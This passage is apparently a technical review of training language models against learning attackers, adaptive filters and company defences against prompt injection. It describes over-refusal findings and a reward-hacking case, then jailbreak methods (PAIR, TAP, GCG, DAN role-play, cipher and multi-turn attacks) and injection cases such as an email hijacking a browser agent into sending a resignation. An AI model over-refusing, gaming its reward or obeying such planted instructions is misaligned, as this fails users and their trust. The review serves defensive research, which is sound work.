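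Another gap in the proof is that it assumes the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt. A language model samples its answers, so the argument shows only that its average reward on each prompt is at least 0. Suppose a defender answers an ambiguous prompt perfectly 90% of the time, for a reward of 1, and harmfully 10% of the time, for a reward of −1. Its average reward is 0.8, so an attacker seeking the lowest average would choose other prompts, and this one could remain dangerous at equilibrium. A real attacker who can try the prompt ten times would probably get a harmful answer.

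The theorem doesn't rule out a useless model either, since a defender that refuses everything also satisfies its conclusion.

### What self-play added

Liu and colleagues trained five models from the Qwen and Llama families. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B. The first column is the attack success rate on disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, and the second is the share of disguised harmless prompts that the model answered. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4o's. All figures are percentages.

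| Training | Attack success | Harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 74.2 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Fixed prompts | 51.4 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Fixed prompts, with imitation | 50.5 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Self-play, with imitation | 37.2 | 96.9 | 38.1 |
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 30.8 | 94.8 | 37.7 |

Self-play with imitation cut attack success by 37 points, compared with 24 for RL on fixed prompts. Self-play without imitation made the model even safer but much worse at conversation. Hidden reasoning helped this model little but was essential for Llama-3.1-8B, which answered only 53% of the disguised harmless prompts without it.

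The comparison with fixed prompts does not isolate the effect of the attacker's learning. Liu and colleagues describe the fixed prompts as attacks, but their appendix suggests that these were the unmodified seeds, whose requests are undisguised. If so, only the self-play model practised on disguised requests, and some of its advantage may come from the disguises. The self-play model also trained on 50% more examples.

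The judge seems to be a smaller problem. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B once with WildGuard as the judge and once with Qwen3Guard. When they tested both models with WildGuard, attack success on WildJailbreak was 49% for the model trained with WildGuard and 44% for the one trained with Qwen3Guard. If the gains had come from exploiting WildGuard's mistakes, changing the training judge should have made the result worse.

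Self-play took only 44–48% longer than RL on fixed prompts and needed no extra memory, because there was only one model to train. But because the attacker shared its weights with the defender, it sometimes refused to attack. In samples from the second half of training, the Llama attacker refused about a quarter of the rewriting tasks, while the Qwen attackers refused at most 0.11%.

### Separate models and judged pairs

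AdvGame, the method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, gives the attacker and the defender separate weights. Its developers argue that a model that can write harmful attacks on request is necessarily unsafe as a defender. For Llama, they used a version with its safety training removed as the attacker, because the ordinary version would not write attacks.

In each round, the attacker writes two prompts from the same seed, and a judge checks that both keep the seed's meaning. The defender writes two answers to each prompt that passes. The judge then compares the two answers and picks the more helpful one if the seed is harmless, or the better deflection if it is harmful. A deflection engages with the user and offers safe, related information without giving what was asked for. A flat refusal gets a low score.

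The judge then compares the attacker's two prompts by the winning answer to each, reversing its earlier criterion. It prefers the prompt that drew more compliance if the seed was harmful, and the one that drew more deflection if the seed was harmless. The attacker therefore has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

These rewards use swapped criteria, so the attacker earns nothing by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good deflection. If the rewards were strictly opposed, the attacker could easily win this way, and the defender would learn little about jailbreaks.

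Each comparison yields a preference pair, so both models can train with the DPO loss on fresh data. The prompts and answers come from copies of the models that use a running average of each model's recent weights, so the data is slightly off-policy. In theory, the KL penalty gives this game exactly one equilibrium. In that idealised game, the defender's best answer to a prompt does not depend on the attacker, so a learning attacker can help only by changing which prompts the defender practises on.

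### Which parts of AdvGame matter

The developers tested several versions on Qwen2.5-7B. The HarmBench prompts used here are ready-made jailbreaks, and the DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts tell the model to act as a character without restrictions. The first three columns show attack success rates, as judged by GPT-4o. Arena-Hard measures usefulness, and higher scores are better.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
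|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 55.5 |
| Full method, DPO loss | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Attacker does not learn to break the defender | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| Current policies write the data, without averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |
| Full method, IPO loss | 4.7% | 7.8% | 13.0% | 64.4 |
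| GRPO version | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 51.5 |

The fixed attacker still rewrote prompts, but it learned only to follow the output format. Comparing a learning attacker with this one is a better test of the attacker's learning than comparing it with fixed prompts, as in the Self-RedTeam experiments. On WildJailbreak, attack success fell by 53 points with the fixed attacker and by another 8 with the learning one. On HarmBench, the learning attacker made almost no difference. Most of the benefit seems to come from practising on rewritten prompts, although halving the remaining failures on WildJailbreak is still worthwhile.

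The other two changes hurt performance more. When the judge scored answers one at a time, the models earned higher rewards in training but did worse on every test, which suggests reward hacking. Training on data from the current policies gave even worse results, with a WildJailbreak rate of 49.5%. The developers suggest that fully on-policy training overfits to recent changes, while averaging the weights smooths them out. They also release the averaged weights as the finished model, so averaging may improve the model directly as well as improving its training data.

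AdvGame's best versions use the DPO loss or IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the two answers. Both did better than the GRPO version on all three attack tests, but the GRPO version used a judge that scored answers one at a time rather than comparing them side by side. When the DPO version used the same kind of judge, it was about equal to GRPO on HarmBench (14.1% against 14.9%), worse on WildJailbreak and better on DAN. The judge may explain much of DPO's apparent advantage over GRPO. A side-by-side judge also made the GRPO version safer, though less useful.

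Generating the data with averaged weights, which made the data slightly out of date, helped with the other loss but seriously harmed the GRPO version. Its attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 22.3% to 55.6%.

### Attacks that adjust to the model

The results above come from fixed test prompts. The AdvGame developers also ran three attacks, PAIR, TAP and GCG, that search for a weakness in the particular model being tested. PAIR rewrites its prompts after failures. TAP does too, but it explores several lines of attack as a tree. GCG uses the model's gradients to find a string of characters that makes the model comply. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench requests.

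| Model | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Same, with Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Same, with AdvGame (DPO) | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| Same, with Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% |
| Same, with AdvGame (DPO) | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% |

AdvGame reduced the success of the PAIR and TAP attacks far more than Self-RedTeam did. Both attacks use readable prompts, as AdvGame's own attacker does. GCG attacks, which use odd strings of text, still succeeded roughly a quarter of the time against models trained with either method.

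The gap between the two methods also reflects differences in compute and judge size. AdvGame's runs could take up to 48 hours on 16 H200 processors, with a judge of 32 or 70 billion parameters. Self-RedTeam's runs took two to four hours on four H200s, with a judge of 7 billion parameters.

The trained attacker is useful for testing models as well as for training the defender. With ten attempts per request, AdvGame's attacker broke the original Qwen model 55.6% of the time and the trained defender 11.3% of the time. It broke the original model more often than PAIR or TAP did. OpenAI also trains an attacker with RL to find weaknesses in its browser agent.

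### The cost to usefulness

After AdvGame training, the share of harmless prompts resembling jailbreaks that the Llama model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, whereas Qwen's fell only from 100% to 94.4%. The developers think the weaker Llama attacker produced too few convincing examples of such prompts. On XSTest, where only the wording sounds dangerous, Llama's rate rose slightly, from 84.4% to 88.0%, so testing over-refusal with XSTest alone would have missed the problem.

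The GRPO version of AdvGame had a stronger effect in the same direction on Llama. Attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time on WildJailbreak and 0.3% on DAN, but the model answered only 45.6% of the disguised harmless prompts.

The papers on the two methods differ on how much Self-RedTeam reduces a model's usefulness. For Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues report that the AlpacaEval score fell modestly, from 24.7 to 21.4, and the share of disguised harmless prompts the model answered fell from 98.4% to 93.6%. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* reports larger falls for the same model, from 29.9 to 13.1 on AlpacaEval and from 98.8% to 72.8% in the share of harmless prompts answered. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first paper reports a small gain on AlpacaEval and the second a small loss.

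The disagreement is largest for Llama, which the AdvGame developers retrained with the published code, while for Qwen they used the original checkpoint. The retrained Llama may simply have turned out worse, or the training may have differed in some detail. Liu and colleagues' Llama model also dropped to 17.7 on AlpacaEval without the optional imitation.

Both papers show some loss. Liu and colleagues' appendix includes results on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit. Self-RedTeam lowered the score from 74.3% to 68.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 77.3% to 69.3% for Llama. RL on fixed prompts, with the same imitation, lowered the scores about as much, so the learning attacker was probably not the cause.

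### Alternating rounds and a cooperating adviser

Lifelong Safety Alignment, a method by Wang, Qin and colleagues, trains the attacker and the defender in turns. GPT-4o first extracts attack strategies from ten research papers. While the defender stays frozen, an attacker with 32 billion parameters applies these strategies, analyses its failures and tries again. The attacker then learns by imitating its own successful attacks. Next, the defender learns by imitation, without online RL, from refusals to those attacks mixed with ordinary conversations.

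The starting defender, RR, was a version of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had already made resistant to jailbreaks. The trained attacker broke it on 73% of 100 requests, with eight attempts at each. After one round of defence, the same attacker succeeded on 4%. Further training raised the attacker's rate to 9%, and a second round of defence lowered it to 7%, a difference of two requests. Almost all of the defender's improvement came in the first round. The attacker may still have been improving more generally, because its success against another hardened model, which did not train against it, rose from 39% to 60% over the two rounds.

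Wang and colleagues found no loss of ability on 11 standard tests, with an average score of 56.2% before training and 56.3% after. But when the AdvGame developers tested Wang and colleagues' released model, it answered only 11.2% of disguised harmless prompts, compared with 48.4% for RR. It also had the lowest attack success rate on most of the developers' safety tests, but this is much weaker evidence of good training because the model refuses nearly everything that looks suspicious.

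WaltzRL, the method in *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), replaces the attacker with an adviser. It trains one model to converse and another to comment on its answers. If the adviser judges an answer to be unsafe or an unnecessary refusal, it suggests how to improve it, and the first model then revises the answer.

An answer scores 1 if it is both safe and not an unnecessary refusal, and 0 otherwise. The adviser's main reward is the revised answer's score minus the original's, so it is 1 when the advice turns a bad answer into a good one and -1 when it spoils a good one. The adviser gets this reward only if it classified the original answer correctly. Without this condition, its classifications became less accurate during training. It also earns smaller rewards for correct classification and correct format.

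Unsafe answers on WildJailbreak fell from 39.0% to 4.6%, and unnecessary refusals on OR-Bench fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the detailed advice with a stock sentence based on the correct classification, the results were worse, especially for unnecessary refusals.

These figures are for two models working together, since the adviser remains active after release. An attacker has to get past both, as with filters and other defences outside the model's weights. The training prompts were fixed, and no attacker learned during training. WaltzRL shows that training two models together can reduce both harmful answers and over-refusal, but it doesn't test whether the pair can keep up with new attacks.

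### Attacks unlike the training attacker's

All four methods did well on WildJailbreak or against their own attackers. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame also took their seeds from WildJailbreak, although its test prompts use disguises collected from real users. Other attacks are a harder test of whether the gains generalise. The table gives attack success rates for Liu and colleagues' models trained with imitation and either RL on fixed prompts or self-play.

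| Model | WildJailbreak: fixed, self-play | DAN: fixed, self-play | HarmBench: fixed, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5%, 53.9% | 32.8%, 33.0% | 19.3%, 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6%, 48.9% | 21.4%, 22.2% | 15.9%, 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5%, 37.2% | 10.4%, 10.6% | 8.4%, 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9%, 21.4% | 23.0%, 23.9% | 13.7%, 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety training removed | 43.2%, 24.0% | 45.2%, 39.6% | 26.0%, 22.1% |

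Self-play was better than fixed prompts on WildJailbreak for every model. On DAN it helped only the model without earlier safety training, and on HarmBench the differences were small and neither method was consistently better. The imitation data may partly explain these mixed results. Without that data, self-play also beat fixed prompts on DAN for all three Qwen models, with rates of 4.0% for self-play and 12.2% for fixed prompts on the largest, but the models trained this way were much worse at conversation.

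AdvGame has a similar weakness. On Llama, it reduced attack success to below 8% on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, but only from 49.3% to 42.0% on DAN. RR, which used no learning attacker, had an attack success rate of 1% on DAN in the same tests. The DAN prompts were public long before AdvGame, yet training against an attacker that kept learning gave little protection against them.

Attacks spread over several messages, which Self-RedTeam's attacker never sends, also remained effective. In X-Teaming, one model plans a conversation that leads gradually to the harmful request, and another conducts the conversation. X-Teaming's success rate against Qwen2.5-14B fell from 76% to 66% after self-play. The test used 50 requests, so the drop from 38 successful attacks to 33 could easily be chance. PAIR's success rate against the same model fell by about half, from 21.8% to 10.8%.

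In Lifelong Safety Alignment, the model improved slowly against an attack it had not trained on. Simple Adaptive Attack, which adjusts its prompts by trial and error, succeeded 100% of the time against the starting model, 96% after one round of training and 38% after two. These rates are based on a fixed rule for recognising success, but a model used as a judge classified most of the attacks on the starting model as failures.

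On balance, training against a learning attacker protects best against readable, single-message attacks that resemble the attacker's own. The GCG results show some protection against other kinds of attack too, but it is hard to predict where that protection will fail.

Even the adaptive tests here may be too easy, because AdvGame's developers ran PAIR, TAP and GCG with default settings. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that testers should design attacks for each defence and devote substantial resources to them. They did this for 12 published defences, some of them trained on existing attacks, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the 12 had originally been reported to have attack success rates close to zero. AdvGame appeared two months later, so its low attack success rates have not yet been tested in this way.

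## Experiments with defences that update after new attacks

Training a model against an attacker that learns can take days, and developers then have to test the whole model again before releasing it. To respond faster, they can leave the model's weights unchanged and update a smaller component in front of it, such as a program that rewrites prompts or a filter that blocks them. In experiments, these components have adapted to a new attack after very few examples. However, most of these experiments begin after the attack has been found, and finding it may take longer than adapting to it.

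### Rewriting prompts during an attack

Attacks such as PAIR use each refusal to write a better prompt. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, use the same refusals to improve the defence. A small language model, with at most 410 million parameters, rewrites the user's prompt to make any disguised request plain. The main model, whose weights never change, then answers the rewritten prompt.

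Before deployment, the rewriter learns to recover the original harmful request from its disguised version. RL then rewards it when the main model refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones well. After deployment, the system treats a prompt as an attack if the main model's reply contains one of 208 stock refusal phrases. It then updates the rewriter by RL so that the main model refuses similar prompts more reliably. In the experiments, the rewriter was updated after every five inputs.

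An attacker who sends hundreds of nearly identical prompts could push the rewriter too far in one direction. To prevent this, the system keeps a running average $v$ of past gradients (the directions in which earlier updates moved the weights). It splits each new gradient $g$ into a part along $v$ and a remainder, and shrinks the first part:

$$g_{\parallel}=\frac{g\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v,\qquad g'=\lambda\,g_{\parallel}+(g-g_{\parallel}).$$

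The experiments use $\lambda=0.01$, which keeps 1% of the repeated part. For example, if $v$ points along the first axis and $g$ is $(3,1)$, the update uses $(0.03,1)$. The system also penalises large departures from the original rewriter and replays some old training prompts. On Llama 3, removing the damping raised attack success by 10.9 points, and removing the replay raised it by 1.1 points.

The table gives average attack success rates, as judged by Llama Guard, for four trial-and-error attacks on GPT-4o mini and five on the other models. When testing an attack, Kaneko and colleagues left it out of the rewriter's earlier training.

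| Main model | No defence | Fixed rewriter | Rewriter with online updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 43% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94% | 55% | 32% |

The updates lowered attack success by 15 to 23 points compared with the fixed rewriter and added only a few milliseconds per prompt on average.

The system's weak point is that it updates only after the main model refuses a prompt, so it does not learn from a jailbreak that works at the first attempt. If the main model wrongly refuses a harmless question, the system treats that question as an attack and may make such refusals more likely. Kaneko and colleagues found that the main models predicted good answers to harmless questions slightly better with the rewriter than without it, but this measure does not count needless refusals.

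### Multiplying a few observed attacks

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) start from attacks that have succeeded. They assume that a developer can recognise a harmful answer only after the user has received it, perhaps because a thorough check takes too long. They use a second language model to imitate the observed prompt for many other harmful goals, with 1,000 attempts per attack strategy. They then train Llama Guard 2, a filter that reads incoming prompts, on the imitations and harmless prompts.

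Peng and colleagues tested six attack strategies on three main models. After the filter had trained on one observed example of each strategy and imitations of that example, attack success fell by 99.6% on the same versions of the attacks and by 93.6% on unfamiliar variants. Most of this reduction came from the imitations. When the filter trained only on the observed examples, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations.

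The unfamiliar variants were still closely related to the known attacks. For example, the filter trained on requests written in a Caesar cipher or in ASCII codes and was tested on requests in Morse code. The results show that a filter can learn a family of attacks from one member, but not that it can anticipate a new family. A simpler defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, cut the success of known attacks more than 15-fold after one example but did much worse on the variants.

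The filter refused only slightly more ordinary chat prompts than before. However, Peng and colleagues had adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate steady, and they drew the harmless prompts for training and testing from the same collection. Because these were everyday requests, the test gives little evidence of how the filter handles harmless requests that look harmful.

Peng and colleagues point out that a patch comes too late if a single answer can cause serious harm. Rapid response suits cases where misuse requires many exchanges, or where attackers first try a new jailbreak on something minor.

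*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted the framework in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards and that OpenAI has proposed a similar loop for agents. It also reports that an attacker who poisons 1% of the training data can corrupt the updated filter.

Another successor, *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), tries to detect new attacks automatically. It uses a filter built from GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters. The filter flags prompts that are far from its training data, then trains on them one at a time. Against ten kinds of jailbreak, it reached its best detection rate after 2 to 38 updates, with a median of 2. Requests in Zulu or in Base64, a standard text encoding, took more updates than most.

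That speed depends on the flagged prompts being attacks. In the experiment, the filter updated only on known jailbreaks. In real use, a harmless question in Zulu might also look unfamiliar, and the filter could learn to block it.

### A filter trained against an evolving attacker

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated attacker instead of waiting for real attacks. The attacker keeps a list of disguise strategies, which grows from 50 to 200 during training. It collects some from public sources and creates others by combining, altering and refining old ones. A new strategy joins the list only if it succeeds at least 80% of the time against a test model. When the filter blocks a prompt, the attacker can apply another strategy on top of the first, and it records which sequences work.

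The filter starts as Qwen3Guard, an existing model with 8 billion parameters, and trains for 20 rounds. Each round has 500 examples, 50 of them harmful. The attacker disguises both harmful and harmless prompts to make the current filter misjudge them. Each example keeps the label of the original prompt, so the filter cannot do well by treating every disguised prompt as harmful.

After the last round, the filter caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard before this training and 89.0% for the best competing filter. Qi and colleagues also trained versions on the same number of examples but with attacks from different sources.

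| Attacks used in training | Average share of harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Fixed set, written in advance by the final attacker | 89.6% |
| Fresh attacks from an unchanging list of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| Fresh attacks from an unchanging list of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Fresh attacks from a growing list, without feedback from the current filter | 91.7% |
| Full method | 95.0% |

This is an unusually clean comparison of new attacks with fixed ones. With 200 strategies in both cases, writing new attacks against the current filter added 2.9 points, and letting the attacker evolve added another 2.5. Some of these small differences might not appear if the experiment were repeated, since the listed training settings give only one random seed.

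The gains also carried over to some unfamiliar attacks. Qi and colleagues kept several families of attack out of training and used them to disguise 100 requests. These attacks got past an early version of the filter 54% of the time and the final version 26% of the time. A filter trained against a fixed list of 50 strategies failed 49% of the time. The test prompts were not adapted to the filter, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more than 26% of the time.

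### Updating the filter or retraining the model

A filter is usually quicker to update than a full model. Yang and colleagues trained theirs in 1.5 hours on one graphics card, and each later update used a single prompt. Testing a full model can take much longer than training it, as it did for Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues. A filter generates no answers, so its developers mainly need to check which attacks it misses and which harmless prompts it blocks.

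A bad filter update is also easier to reverse than a bad update to the main model. The operator can restore the previous filter without changing the main model, but restoring an old checkpoint of the main model loses every other improvement in the new one. A rewriter that updates itself during use is easy to restore only if the operator regularly saves copies.

Filters have no clear advantage in handling harmless requests. DARWIN's filter allowed 97.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest but only 80.0% of those in JBB-Behaviors, a harder set, where the best competing filter allowed 59.0%. When Qi and colleagues trained their filter without harmless examples, it allowed only 25.0% of the harder set and 58.2% of a set of ordinary common-sense questions. A team that hurriedly trains a filter only on new attacks could therefore block a large share of its users' harmless requests.

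In an extreme case from *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a filter called Prompt Guard stopped all nine kinds of jailbreak but also blocked every harmless prompt from XSTest. Such filters can only allow or block a prompt, whereas a well-trained model can decline the dangerous part of a request and help with the rest.

The best argument for a filter is that updating it cannot make the main model worse at mathematics or programming, although the update can still damage the filter. When Yang and colleagues updated all of their filter's weights, it scored 80% on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts. It scored 85% when they trained only a small set of added weights, with almost the same protection against the new attacks. A rewriter is riskier than a filter because it changes the wording of prompts that the main model then answers.

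### What a filter leaves exposed

A filter leaves the main model as vulnerable as before, so an attack that gets past the filter works as well as it would without one. Anyone who downloads an open model can also run it without the filter.

A filter may also receive less input than the model does. DARWIN's filter is instructed to judge only the last user message, so a harmful request that develops over several innocent-looking messages might pass. The gap is wider for agents. Mia and colleagues note that a check on the user's first prompt misses instructions that arrive later through retrieved documents, stored memory or tool output. Prompt injections arrive this way. A check on the final answer comes too late to stop actions the agent has already taken. Developers can add checks at each of these points, but every check takes time and can make mistakes.

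Retraining builds the defence into the model, which has the context, but the model still needs updates. DARWIN's attacker, with up to 60 attempts per request, broke the released Lifelong Safety Alignment model 92% of the time, even though that model had trained against an attacker of its own. It is probably sensible to block a new attack with the filter first, then retrain the model on the same examples.

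### Measuring the delay

A fair test of adaptation would present attacks and harmless prompts in the order they appeared, and update the defence using only those already presented. The main results would be the delay between an attack's first use and working protection, and the number of harmful answers given in the meantime. The delay includes the time to notice the attack, train on it, test the update and release it.

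Suppose a new jailbreak draws 200 harmful answers a day, and the developer takes five days to notice it and one more to update the defence. Users then receive 1,200 harmful answers. Halving the update time would prevent 100 of them, while halving the time to notice the attack would prevent 500. After the update, testers should try variants of the attack, let an attacker adjust to the new defence, and retest older attacks and harmless requests.

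Of the existing studies, the one by Yang and colleagues comes closest to measuring how quickly a defence adapts, but it counts updates rather than hours. They also updated one filter on all ten attacks in turn and reported how well it detected each attack after training on it. This does not show whether the filter still caught earlier attacks. Peng and colleagues count the examples a defence needs, and Qi and colleagues compare versions of the filter from different stages of training. Kaneko and colleagues average attack success over a whole stream of prompts, so their main results do not show how soon the protection began.

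*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides better material for such a test, with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The dates let a tester measure how many days a filter takes to catch up with a new attack. Only a company's own records can show how long it needs to test and release the updated filter.

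## What companies report from deployed systems

Companies that sell language models can observe real attacks and users, and several retrain their models on what they observe. Their public accounts are mostly blog posts, with few measured results and hardly any controls. The most detailed account of training on live users comes from a maker of programming tools and does not cover safety.

### Anthropic's weekly retraining in 2022

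Retraining on fresh feedback is older than DPO. In 2022, Bai and colleagues retrained weekly on crowdworkers' newest comparisons because the preference model, which scored answers during RL, became unreliable at high scores. Its training data contained few answers good enough to score that high. The latest policy wrote more of them, so comparisons of its answers added the missing data. RL also tends to make a model's answers more alike, so they kept several versions of the model in use at once to vary the data.

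Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final models to those trained only on the original comparisons. However, the final models were also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two more models with the same settings and amount of data. The first learned from about 44,000 comparisons of answers by early models. The second learned from about 15,000 of these, 15,000 from the weekly retrained models, and 15,000 from an intermediate set-up in which a preference model chose the best of several answers. Crowdworkers preferred the second, so the newer comparisons were themselves better training data.

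That experiment measured only helpfulness. The harmlessness data had a flaw that weekly collection could not fix. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies, so the models learned what to avoid but little about how to reply well to a hostile user. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They hoped to ask crowdworkers to pick the best reply in future.

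### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

Prompt injection gives companies a stronger reason to retrain often, since anyone who can send an email or publish a web page can try a new attack. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is a browser with an agent that reads pages, clicks and types for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI finds injections and trains the agent against them.

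The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained with RL to hijack the agent. It drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on that text and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and can repeat the cycle several times before finalising it. OpenAI does not show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker has an advantage over external ones. OpenAI chose RL partly because an attack may need dozens or even hundreds of steps, and whether it worked is clear only at the end.

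In one example, the attacker planted an email that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf instead. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent to ignore such injections, prioritising the injections that still work. By December 2025, it had released one of these versions to all Atlas users. It also uses the attacks that the attacker discovers to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model, and it can feed attacks by real adversaries into the same process.

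The method resembles academic training against a learning attacker, but OpenAI released the trained agent to the public. OpenAI gives no success rates for attacks before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. It also doesn't report how long the fix took or whether the agent became worse at harmless tasks. Because OpenAI doesn't name the loss it used to train the agent, Atlas isn't evidence that online RL trains a defender better than DPO does. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

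Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes outside experts who doubt that this approach addresses the underlying problem. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security argues that automated attackers can catch obvious failures, but that agents still lack clear limits on what they may do and whose instructions they should follow. Such limits would reduce the damage even when an injection succeeds. OpenAI already offers some, including a mode in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts.

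### Success rates for GPT-Red

OpenAI published some figures seven months later in *GPT-Red* (2026). GPT-Red is an attacker that OpenAI trained by RL together with a varied group of defender models. The attacker was rewarded for successful attacks, and the defenders were rewarded for resisting them and completing the original task, so a defender that abandoned its task at the first sign of an attack would have scored poorly. The training used about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs.

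GPT-Red found a successful attack on an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of scenarios that differed from those in its training, compared with 13% for human testers. It also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and to cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had produced attacks that planted text imitating the target model's reasoning, which worked at least 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but work less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of what it calls direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the best production model from four months earlier. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

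The 0.05% figure was measured in new test environments, but the attacks came from the same attacker that supplied the training attacks. In academic experiments, models trained this way resisted similar attacks well and other kinds unevenly. Human testers adapting their attacks to GPT-5.6 would be a better test, but OpenAI reports their success rate only against GPT-5.1. The 0.05% is also an average over single attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

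OpenAI also checked for over-refusal and found normal capabilities unaffected, but it gives no figures for either. GPT-Red finished training before it generated attacks for GPT-5.6. OpenAI has used successively stronger attackers on each production model since GPT-5.3, so its published account describes defences that improve over months, from one release to the next.

### Google's quick fixes and slower retraining

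Google DeepMind's experience with Gemini shows why testers need new attacks after each round of training. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes continuously running adaptive attacks against the model and training it to resist them with fine-tuning and RL. Testing with only the old attacks would have made the model seem fairly safe, because their success rate had fallen from 92% to 18%, but one adaptive attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time.

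Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains how Google keeps its collection of attacks up to date for products such as Gmail and Docs. New attacks come from its own testers, automated attackers, outside researchers rewarded for reporting them, and public reports. Google's staff reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates a known one and add it to a catalogue. A language model then writes variants, some for training and others for testing. Google measures a new defence by running simulated attacks on its products with the defence on and then off.

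The catalogue supports both quick and slower fixes. Google can block a known malicious pattern, or require the user to confirm an action, by changing a configuration file, which Gavish notes is faster than retraining a model. Google also uses the variants to retrain its filters and to make Gemini better at ignoring planted instructions. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often and that Gemini is no less efficient at ordinary work, but gives no success rates.

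Checking for duplicate attacks may matter more than it seems. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more of the testers' injections left agents easier to hijack, apparently because many of the injections repeated one attack. An automated attacker can produce thousands of injections overnight, but if most use the same trick, training on them does little to prepare the model for other attacks.

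### Live users as the judge at Cursor

OpenAI and Google use attacks as feedback in these systems. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, uses its customers' reactions as the reward. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the average reward for showing it is

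$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If both changes are relative, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$), so the model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

Cursor needs frequent releases because of how its RL method calculates updates. The method adjusts the policy in the direction

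$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of answer $y$. The average is over the current policy's own answers. After an update, the answers already collected come from an older policy. In a laboratory, the new policy can immediately write more answers for a judge model to score. When the judges are customers, Cursor has to release the new version before it can collect their reactions. With over 400 million requests a day, it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a Tab checkpoint and gather the data for the next step.

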